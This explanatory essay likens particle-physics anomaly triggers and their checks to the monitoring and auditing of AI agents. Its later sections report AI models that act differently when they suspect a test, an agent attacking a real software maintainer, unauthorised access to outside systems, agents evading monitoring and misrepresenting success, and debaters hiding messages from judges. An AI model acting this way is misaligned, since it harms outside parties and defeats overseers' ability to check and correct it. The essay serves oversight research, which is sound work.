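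For AXOL1TL, Zipper used half of 10.5 million zero-bias events for training and the other half to set thresholds. At 40 million crossings a second, accepting 1,000 events a second means accepting 1 in 40,000, or about 131 of the 5.25 million events used to set thresholds. Chance alone makes that count uncertain by about 9%. For a rate of 50 a second, only six or seven events would lie above the threshold, and the uncertainty would be about 40%. Physicists therefore also have to monitor the actual rate once the trigger is running.

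A permitted rate limits the damage a bad network can do. If AXOL1TL selected nothing of value, CMS would waste some bandwidth but still keep the events that the other 141 algorithms select. Vami puts the events that only the two networks select at less than 1% of the total Level-1 rate. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* gives an allowance of about 150 such events a second for CICADA's medium threshold.

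ATLAS physicists have started more cautiously with GELATO, their first trigger of this kind. Giacalone reports that it accepts one event a second at Level 1, while the physicists study how to reach their target of 500 a second.

### Checks on what the networks select

Zero-bias data also show how the selected events differ from ordinary ones. Gandrakota examined the combined masses of pairs of jets, muons and photons in events AXOL1TL selected and found no sign of an artificial bump.

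Zero-bias data are unlikely to contain a rare new particle, though. The 10.5 million events cover only about a quarter of a second of collisions, so a particle that appears once a minute would almost certainly be missing. Physicists use simulated particles to test whether the networks would accept them, as in an injection test. One of Zipper's benchmarks is a Higgs boson that decays into two unknown lighter particles, each of which becomes a pair of bottom quarks. Adding AXOL1TL to the 2023 triggers increased the fraction of these decays that CMS would keep by 46% at a rate of 1,000 events a second, and by 133% at 10,000.

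Physicists can only simulate particles that a theory has already proposed, so they also look for real particles that the networks were not trained to find. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes a plot of the combined mass of muon pairs in events that AXOL1TL selected. The J/psi and the Z boson, which physicists also use to calibrate their electron selections, both appear as clear peaks. AXOL1TL more strongly favours the Z boson, which is heavier and rarer. Kennedy reports a similar check in which CICADA selected events containing top quarks.

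This is good evidence that the scores respond to real physics instead of detector noise, but weaker evidence about unknown particles. A Z boson produces energetic muons, which are among AXOL1TL's inputs and which the older triggers also look for. A new particle that produced only a little scattered energy would be a much harder test.

### Results from 2024

In August 2026 the CMS Collaboration reported that the two networks had selected more than four billion events during 2024. Almost 740 million of these passed no other Level-1 algorithm. Each network took 50 to 80 nanoseconds per event. AXOL1TL accounted for most of the running time because it began taking data in May and CICADA did not start until October, according to slides by Quinnan (2024).

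More than four-fifths of the selected events would therefore have passed another Level-1 algorithm. Many of the rest lie below the energy thresholds of the older triggers, where CMS previously had little data. Physicists still have to analyse the sample, so nobody yet knows whether these events contain anything new.

The CMS Collaboration also reports two limitations. First, the scores drift when the detector or the beam changes, so physicists have to monitor the networks and retrain them periodically. Kennedy saw CICADA's rate vary by up to about 20%, partly with the number of collisions per crossing. Quinnan reports that in AXOL1TL's tests on 2023 data, the highest-scoring event that the older triggers had missed was simply a busy one. The network had been trained on 2018 data, when the number of collisions per crossing was different.

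The other limitation is that both networks are more likely to select busy, energetic events, which the older triggers usually keep already. The physicists did not intend this bias, which comes from the training data, the inputs and the design of the networks. A network that is not designed to find a particular signal can therefore still be much better at finding some signals than others.

### Behaviour guaranteed by construction

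LHCb physicists have instead built some of the behaviour they want into the network. Their trigger runs entirely in software. The particles containing bottom quarks that it looks for typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, so their decay products seem to come from a point away from the original collision.

Candidates that decay very far from the collision are more often background, such as particles produced when something hits the detector. An ordinary network learns to reject them because that gives the best average performance on the training data. But an undiscovered long-lived particle could also decay that far away. Physicists cannot train the network on every such particle, so they want a guarantee that a greater distance never lowers a candidate's score.

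Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, provide this in two steps. They start with a network g whose output cannot change too fast:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ × (sum of the differences between the inputs x and y).

They enforce this limit by scaling down the network's internal weights throughout training. They then add the chosen inputs to the output:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the chosen inputs).

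If λ is 1 and the distance input rises by 2 while the other inputs stay the same, the output of g can fall by at most 2. The added term rises by exactly 2, so the final score f cannot fall. This holds for every input, including kinds of events absent from the training data. A function that never falls as an input rises is called monotonic in that input.

The limit on g also means that a small error in an input can only have a small effect on the score. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by simulating detector faults and comparing LHCb's networks with otherwise identical ones that had effectively no limit. The two kinds of network performed almost equally under normal conditions and with small faults. When the researchers simulated shifting two muon detectors by 2 cm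 in opposite directions, much further than they would expect in practice, the limited network still found 83% of muons, while the other found 75%. A stricter limit would have helped more with large faults but made the network worse under normal conditions.

The monotonic guarantee is also limited to cases where all other inputs stay the same. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) found in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* that efficiency still fell slightly at very large distances, where other inputs tend to look more like background.

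The particle's lifetime is not an input, but several inputs depend on it. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin et al., 2026) describes how this became a problem when LHCb went from about one visible collision per crossing to about five. The software sometimes combined tracks from different collisions into false candidates with long apparent lifetimes, so the network learned to reject long-lived candidates more often. For one type of candidate, simulated efficiency fell by about 2.2 percentage points for each extra picosecond of lifetime above four. Adding a penalty to the training reduced this to about 0.7 points. The penalty works well in simulation, but unlike the monotonic design, it comes with no proof.

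### Monitors that choose which AI actions people see

AI agents take far more actions than people can read, so an overseer may use an automatic monitor as a trigger, scoring each action and showing people only the most suspicious ones. Unlike CMS physicists, the overseer can often store a complete log and search it again with a better monitor, but a later search can't prevent harm that has already happened.

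Shadow running carries over directly to AI oversight. An overseer can run a new monitor on agents' live actions for several weeks while the existing process still makes the decisions, then compare the two case by case. Comparing only the number of alerts could hide many disagreements, as it nearly did in the CMS test crate. The results apply only if the agents behave the same way once the monitor makes the decisions, and some AI systems behave differently when they know someone is watching.

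Rate budgets also apply to AI oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that blocks risky actions by a coding agent, with a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real dangerous ones. Suppose a monitor with these error rates examines a million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. It would flag about 4,000 harmless actions and 83 dangerous ones, and miss 17. If reviewers could read only 1,000 actions a day, the monitor would need a higher threshold for flagging and would miss more dangerous actions.

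The overseer should set the threshold from past data and keep it fixed between adjustments, as CMS physicists do. A sudden rise in alerts would then warn reviewers that something has changed. If the monitor instead always showed the 1,000 highest-scoring actions, the number of alerts would be the same on a disastrous day as on a normal one.

A monotonic monitor is also possible if the inputs are measurable quantities. For example, its design could guarantee that the score never falls when an action deletes more files, with everything else the same. An agent could still avoid a high score by deleting the files in a hundred small steps, unless the monitor also counted the total. Such a guarantee is much harder to write for a property like deceptiveness, which has no agreed measurement.

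### How many audits are enough

The equivalent of zero-bias data is a random audit, in which people examine some actions regardless of the score a monitor gave them. To measure what the monitor misses, the overseer can examine a random sample of the actions the monitor did not flag.

Suppose a fraction p of these actions are failures, and auditors recognise every failure they see. The probability of finding none in n audits is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If n audits find no failures, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that

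failure rate < 3 / n.

If 3,000 audits find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million audits without a failure. At one minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 4.7 in three million, and the overseer would then need 4.7 million audits in total, with no further failures, to reach one in a million.

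Even one in a million may be too many. If agents take ten million actions a day, it allows ten failures daily.

### Audits need someone who can judge

The formula assumes that auditors notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction s, the limit becomes 3 / (s × n).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that s can be very small. In a coding study, 1,053 paid testers had to approve or reject an AI agent's commands, and each saw one clearly dangerous command that the researchers had planted. The testers rejected 13.6% of the planted commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

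For audits, the relevant cases are those that the automatic check missed. It missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers caught only six of these, or about 5%. With s = 5%, clean audits show much less:

| Clean audits | Limit if auditors notice every failure | Limit if they notice 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Dedicated auditors would probably do better than these testers, who were in the middle of other work and did not know what the study was measuring. An overseer can measure s by planting known failures among the audited cases. But if nobody can recognise a kind of failure, s is zero for it, and no number of audits can put an upper limit on its rate. Scalable oversight is meant to address this situation. Random audits can therefore verify a monitor of actions that people understand, such as deleting a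 database, but not a monitor of research arguments that nobody can evaluate.

### Rare and severe failures

Even perfect auditors will usually miss a rare event. If they examine 1% of all actions and ten actions are catastrophic, they have a 90% chance of missing all ten.

Anthropic's sample of 10,000 ordinary actions was large enough to measure false alarms accurately, but dangerous actions are too rare for a sample of that size to measure misses. So the company collected 52 dangerous actions that employees had rejected or someone had flagged afterwards. The automatic check missed 17% of them, but with so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The collection also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the check may be worse at catching.

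An overseer can improve its odds of catching serious failures by auditing risky actions more often. Suppose 1% of actions could do serious damage because they change a company's live systems. If 3,000 audits of those actions find no serious failures, that puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of serious failures among them, or 1 in 100,000 across all actions. Reaching the same limit by sampling randomly from all actions would take 300,000 audits. This works only if the overseer has correctly identified which actions can do serious damage.

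Physicists can make up for missed events by collecting more data, but a catastrophic action by an AI agent may do its damage the first time it happens.

Specific rules are a better defence than anomaly detection against dangers that people can already describe. An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong address may use the same command as many harmless transfers, so an anomaly monitor could give the transfer a low score. A rule about confidential files would catch it. CMS physicists kept all 141 purpose-built algorithms when they added AXOL1TL and CICADA, and they count the events that only the new networks select. An overseer could similarly judge an anomaly monitor by how many real problems it finds that existing rules missed.

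## Systems that react to tests, questions without measurable answers, and errors that cannot be undone

When CMS physicists tested AXOL1TL on a duplicate of their trigger, the test had no effect on the collisions. A capable AI agent, however, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Overseeing AI also differs from studying nature in that many of the questions have no measurable answer and some mistakes cannot be undone.

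### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracks how easily a monitor could catch a model doing something undesirable. Its researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

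*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives examples. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion affects a model's choices, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during each test conversation, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared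 with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other test results.

A small experiment suggests that the adjustment could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that invites cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but peralice tentatively concludes that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much.

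Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of an overseer's tests and breaks the rule in only 1% of those. The overseer would measure a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

The gap between 2.8% and 10% is a systematic uncertainty, so more tests would not reduce it. An overseer who knew which tests the model had recognised could exclude them and use the rest. But if the model recognised 96% of 1,000 tests, only 40 would remain, with about four violations.

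### When a model's answers do not predict its actions

In July 2026, an AISI test affected people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times with internet access switched on. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious one, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project, and in its reasoning it treated the project's maintainer as part of the exercise.

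Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, simulated the situation. They let the model continue from a summary of its earlier work, and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they included about four of these and asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. Even when they also told it explicitly not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where the models themselves called the attack harmful.

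In physics terms, direct questions were a poor control region for the models' actions. An overseer who had only interviewed the models would have thought them much safer than they were.

Test awareness also affected the investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it suspected a simulation too often. Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but they think this may be partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

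Models also make the opposite error and treat a real environment as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated.

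Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests that four models, most of them from 2025, could not reliably distinguish from real use. But in the same month, AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

Another option is to study real use directly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, in about 2% of sessions each. The statistical uncertainty on each figure is only about 0.15 percentage points, but the figures exclude any misconduct that the search did not recognise.

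### Which physics practices need an unsuspecting system

Physicists' procedures differ in how much they depend on the tested system behaving normally:

| Practice | Does it fail if the AI system recognises tests? |
|---|---|
| Measuring an error rate on known cases | Yes, if the system takes more care on those cases |
| Planting temptations to see whether an agent misbehaves | Yes |
| Running a new monitor in shadow | Partly, because agents may change their behaviour once the monitor has power over them |
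| Running a frozen program on sealed datasets | Only if the program can tell the sealed data from real data |
| Auditing a random sample of real work | No, if the overseer chooses the sample after the agent has acted |
| Blind analysis | No, because it hides the answer and not the test |
| Correcting for the number of attempts | No, if the record comes from the computer that ran them |
| Repeating a measurement with other equipment | No for a fact about the world, but yes for a claim about how the AI system behaves |

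The practices that still work under these conditions mostly check a finished piece of work, while those that fail use a system's behavior in one situation to predict its behavior in another.

### Checking a prover nobody trusts

Interactive proofs, a method from computer science, offer one response to the problem of test awareness. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover, which may lie in any way. The prover already knows it is being tested, so it gains nothing by recognising the test. A useful protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover is likely to convince the verifier of a false one.

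Debate is the best-known protocol of this kind in AI safety. It lets a weak judge check a very long computation, but the proof that it works assumes that one of the two debaters is truthful. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. It uses the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later, which erases the model's memory of everything in between.

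Suppose an AI system examines a company's records and concludes that the company broke a law. The conclusion follows, by a fixed rule, from 10,000 small judgments, such as whether the company declared a particular payment. A person could make any one of these judgments but not all of them. Suppose also that the conclusion is robust, in that it would stay the same if up to 5% of the judgments changed. In outline, the protocol works like this:

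1. The prover reaches its conclusion and compiles a record of every judgment and of every step that combines them. It writes the record in an error-correcting code, so that an invalid record differs from every valid one in many places.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state. It does not read the record, which is far too long.
3. The verifier asks for one small piece of the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another piece. It repeats this as often as necessary.
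4. It uses some of the pieces to check that the recorded judgments really lead to the conclusion.
5. It picks some judgments at random and asks a person for the right answers.
6. It accepts the conclusion only if everything matches.

If the conclusion is false but follows from the recorded judgments, more than 5% of those judgments must be wrong. The chance that 60 random checks all miss the wrong ones is less than 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and 90 checks reduce it to 1%. These numbers depend only on how robust the conclusion is, so a conclusion based on a million judgments would need no more checks.

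Restoring the saved state stops the prover from inventing the record as it goes along. If it remembered earlier questions, it could choose each answer to fit its previous answers. After a restoration, it has no memory of the verifier's other questions, so it can do no better than if it had fixed the whole record beforehand. Physicists freeze an analysis before unblinding for a similar reason.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

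- The conclusion is robust to a known fraction of wrong judgments.
- The prover has no memory that survives the restoration, such as a note in a file on another computer.
- Somebody has written down the rule that leads from the judgments to the conclusion.
- The judgments that the verifier obtains from people are correct.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on artificial computations in which a small program that classifies handwritten digits made up to 67 million judgments. The verifier typically checked about 76 of them, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. By the arithmetic above, so few checks are enough only if the result would still hold with about 30% of the judgments wrong, which is a demanding requirement for a real conclusion. The verifier saved time only on computations with more than about seven million judgments. On the largest, it took an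 eighth as long as repeating the whole computation. The experiment does not show how well the method would work if people, rather than a program, made the judgments.

### Verifiers who make mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes. The person checks one detail at a time, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once the number of passed checks reaches a threshold fixed in advance. The paper's example is an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts.

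Suppose the schedule violates 10 of its 50 requirements. A randomly chosen check has an 80% chance of passing, so 14 checks would all pass only about 4% of the time. If the reviewer handles each check of a correct schedule properly 98% of the time, a correct schedule would pass all 14 about 75% of the time. Adding checks makes the reviewer more likely to reject a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

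If the schedule violates only one requirement, the reviewer needs 149 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting it below 5%. That is about three times the work of checking every requirement once, and a correct schedule would pass all of them only 5% of the time. Random checks therefore save effort only if a false claim is wrong in many places. The rewinding protocol requires a robust conclusion for the same reason, since an argument with 100 steps can fail because of a single false one.

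The theory covers only claims that are either true or false, and anyone applying it has to supply a limit on how often a false claim can pass a check. In the paper's simulations, language models played both the prover and the verifier on difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not all, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the others. In two stress tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend. The simulations don't show how reliable human verifiers would be.

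### Correct verdicts with side effects

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debater conveys to the judge. The paper analyses debate with cross-examination, in which one debater goes through a long computation and states the probability of each step's outcome. The opponent can challenge any step, and the verifier then examines only that step. The verifier has to tolerate small errors because it estimates the true probability from a limited sample.

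A debater can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the true probability of a "yes" is 50% at every step, and the debater always states 51%. No single step looks suspicious, but over 40,000 steps the false figure produces about 400 extra "yes" outcomes, four times the usual scatter of 100. The debater could use this pattern to convey information about something unrelated to the question while the verdict remains correct. Holland and colleagues show that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

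A debater could answer a safety question correctly while choosing and ordering true statements so that the judge comes to trust a particular company. Holland and colleagues suggest that the opponent should also look for persistent small errors over many consecutive steps. This gives the verifier more work and limits the strategy they studied, but it does not remove all hidden influence from the transcript. Their argument is theoretical, so it shows that such influence is possible but not how often models attempt it.

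### How oversight depends on the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability

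1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

or 91% for a gap of 400 points. Each model received one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers then worked out how these scores depend on general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes.

They used the results to study chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. If ten steps each had a 95% chance, the whole chain would succeed only 60% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

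| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through conversation | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI system's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The rates are lower still for larger gaps. Debate did best, but its judges were right only about half the time, which is roughly what they would achieve by picking a side at random. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in debate, and more capable debaters were no better at defeating them.

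These estimates come from simple games played by models that are now well behind the best. The debate game also assumed that the two debaters would not cooperate to deceive the judge. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to current systems, but they are very far from the standards that Engels and colleagues cite from other industries, such as less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

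### Questions without a measurable answer

Even a perfect protocol needs a claim that is either true or false. Physicists usually want a number with an uncertainty, which a later measurement can check. Overseers may have to decide which line of research is promising, whether a strategy is wise, or how likely a new model is to deceive people. Experts can disagree about such questions, and they can be wrong even when they agree. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea, but there may be no decisive experiment to correct a mistaken safety assessment.

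Nobody can test the coverage of a safety assessment on simulated repetitions, as physicists do with their results. A developer who says that a new system has a 1% chance of being dangerous gets only one outcome. A safe outcome is 99% likely if the estimate is right and 90% likely if the true chance is 10%, so it hardly distinguishes between them. Even safe releases of ten comparable systems would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of danger was below 26% per release.

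Many safety questions also lack a null hypothesis that anyone can model, because no theory predicts how many strange or dishonest actions a safe AI system would take. An overseer can compare a new model with an earlier one, but this only shows whether they differ.

The choice of null hypothesis also matters. If the null hypothesis is that the system is safe, weak tests will fail to reject it, so a developer could get a good result by testing badly. If it is instead that the system is dangerous, the overseer has to predict how a dangerous system would behave in the tests, and one that recognises tests may behave just like a safe system.

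In an earlier example, a deceptive model passed each of ten independent tests half the time, so ten passes reduced the probability of deception from 50% to about 0.1%. If the model instead recognises 96% of tests and always passes those, it has a 98% chance of passing each test and an 82% chance of passing all ten. Ten passes then reduce the probability of deception only from 50% to 45%.

One remedy is to break a hard question into small ones that people can answer. But if people tend to make the same mistake on the small questions, the combined answer will contain that mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their views on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

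Overseers can also ask for forecasts that can later be checked against measurements. An AI system that calls a new coding agent trustworthy could predict how many serious violations reviewers will find in the agent's first 10,000 sessions. A poor forecast would be a reason to doubt the assessment, but a good one would be weaker evidence in its favour, since everyday misconduct may be a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe.

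### Mistakes that nobody can take back

A false discovery in particle physics wastes money and time and damages reputations, but later work can correct it, as happened with the CDF bump and the 750 GeV excess.

Critics of plans to automate alignment research argue that AI safety lacks this kind of feedback. Nobody can safely test whether a system would misuse a power grid by giving it control of one. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before they find the error. They may also use that system to assess its successor, so the error could spread to later systems.

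Feedback can arrive late even when the harm is limited. One of the four incidents Anthropic investigated happened in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August because its first search had missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

### Decisions that can be staged

The counter-argument is that overseers seldom have to make one final decision. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes audits before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigation after an incident. A developer can release a model to a few users, limit what it may do, and extend its access gradually. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

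How much an overseer can reverse depends on the decision:

| Decision | Can the overseer reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model from the developer's own servers | Yes, by withdrawing it | Harm done in the meantime |
| Letting an agent edit files | Mostly, with backups | Confidential data that has already left |
| Accepting AI-written code or research | Yes, if records show what depends on it | Later work, including new models, that contains the error |
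| Letting an agent send messages or money | Partly | Other people's reactions, and payments nobody can recover |
| Giving an AI system control of an essential service | Only while people can still run it themselves | Damage during the change back |
| Publishing a model's weights | No | Copies that anyone can keep and modify |
| Publishing instructions for a dangerous weapon | No | Knowledge that nobody can recall |

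Even when a decision can be reversed, somebody has to notice the problem in time, and Taylor and colleagues found that monitoring is becoming harder. Restoring an AI model to a saved state doesn't undo the effects of its actions. Overman and Bayati proved a guarantee for their adjustable threshold, but it also requires a harmless fallback at every step. An agent halfway through changing a live system may not have one, because stopping there could also do damage.

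A staged release helps more when dangerous systems are likely to cause visible problems early. Suppose a new system has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If 90% of dangerous systems cause visible problems in a small trial, a trial without problems reduces that chance to 0.2%. If 20% do, it only falls to 1.6%. Ordinary software faults often appear in a small trial, but a model that can detect that it is being tested might behave well until it has more access.
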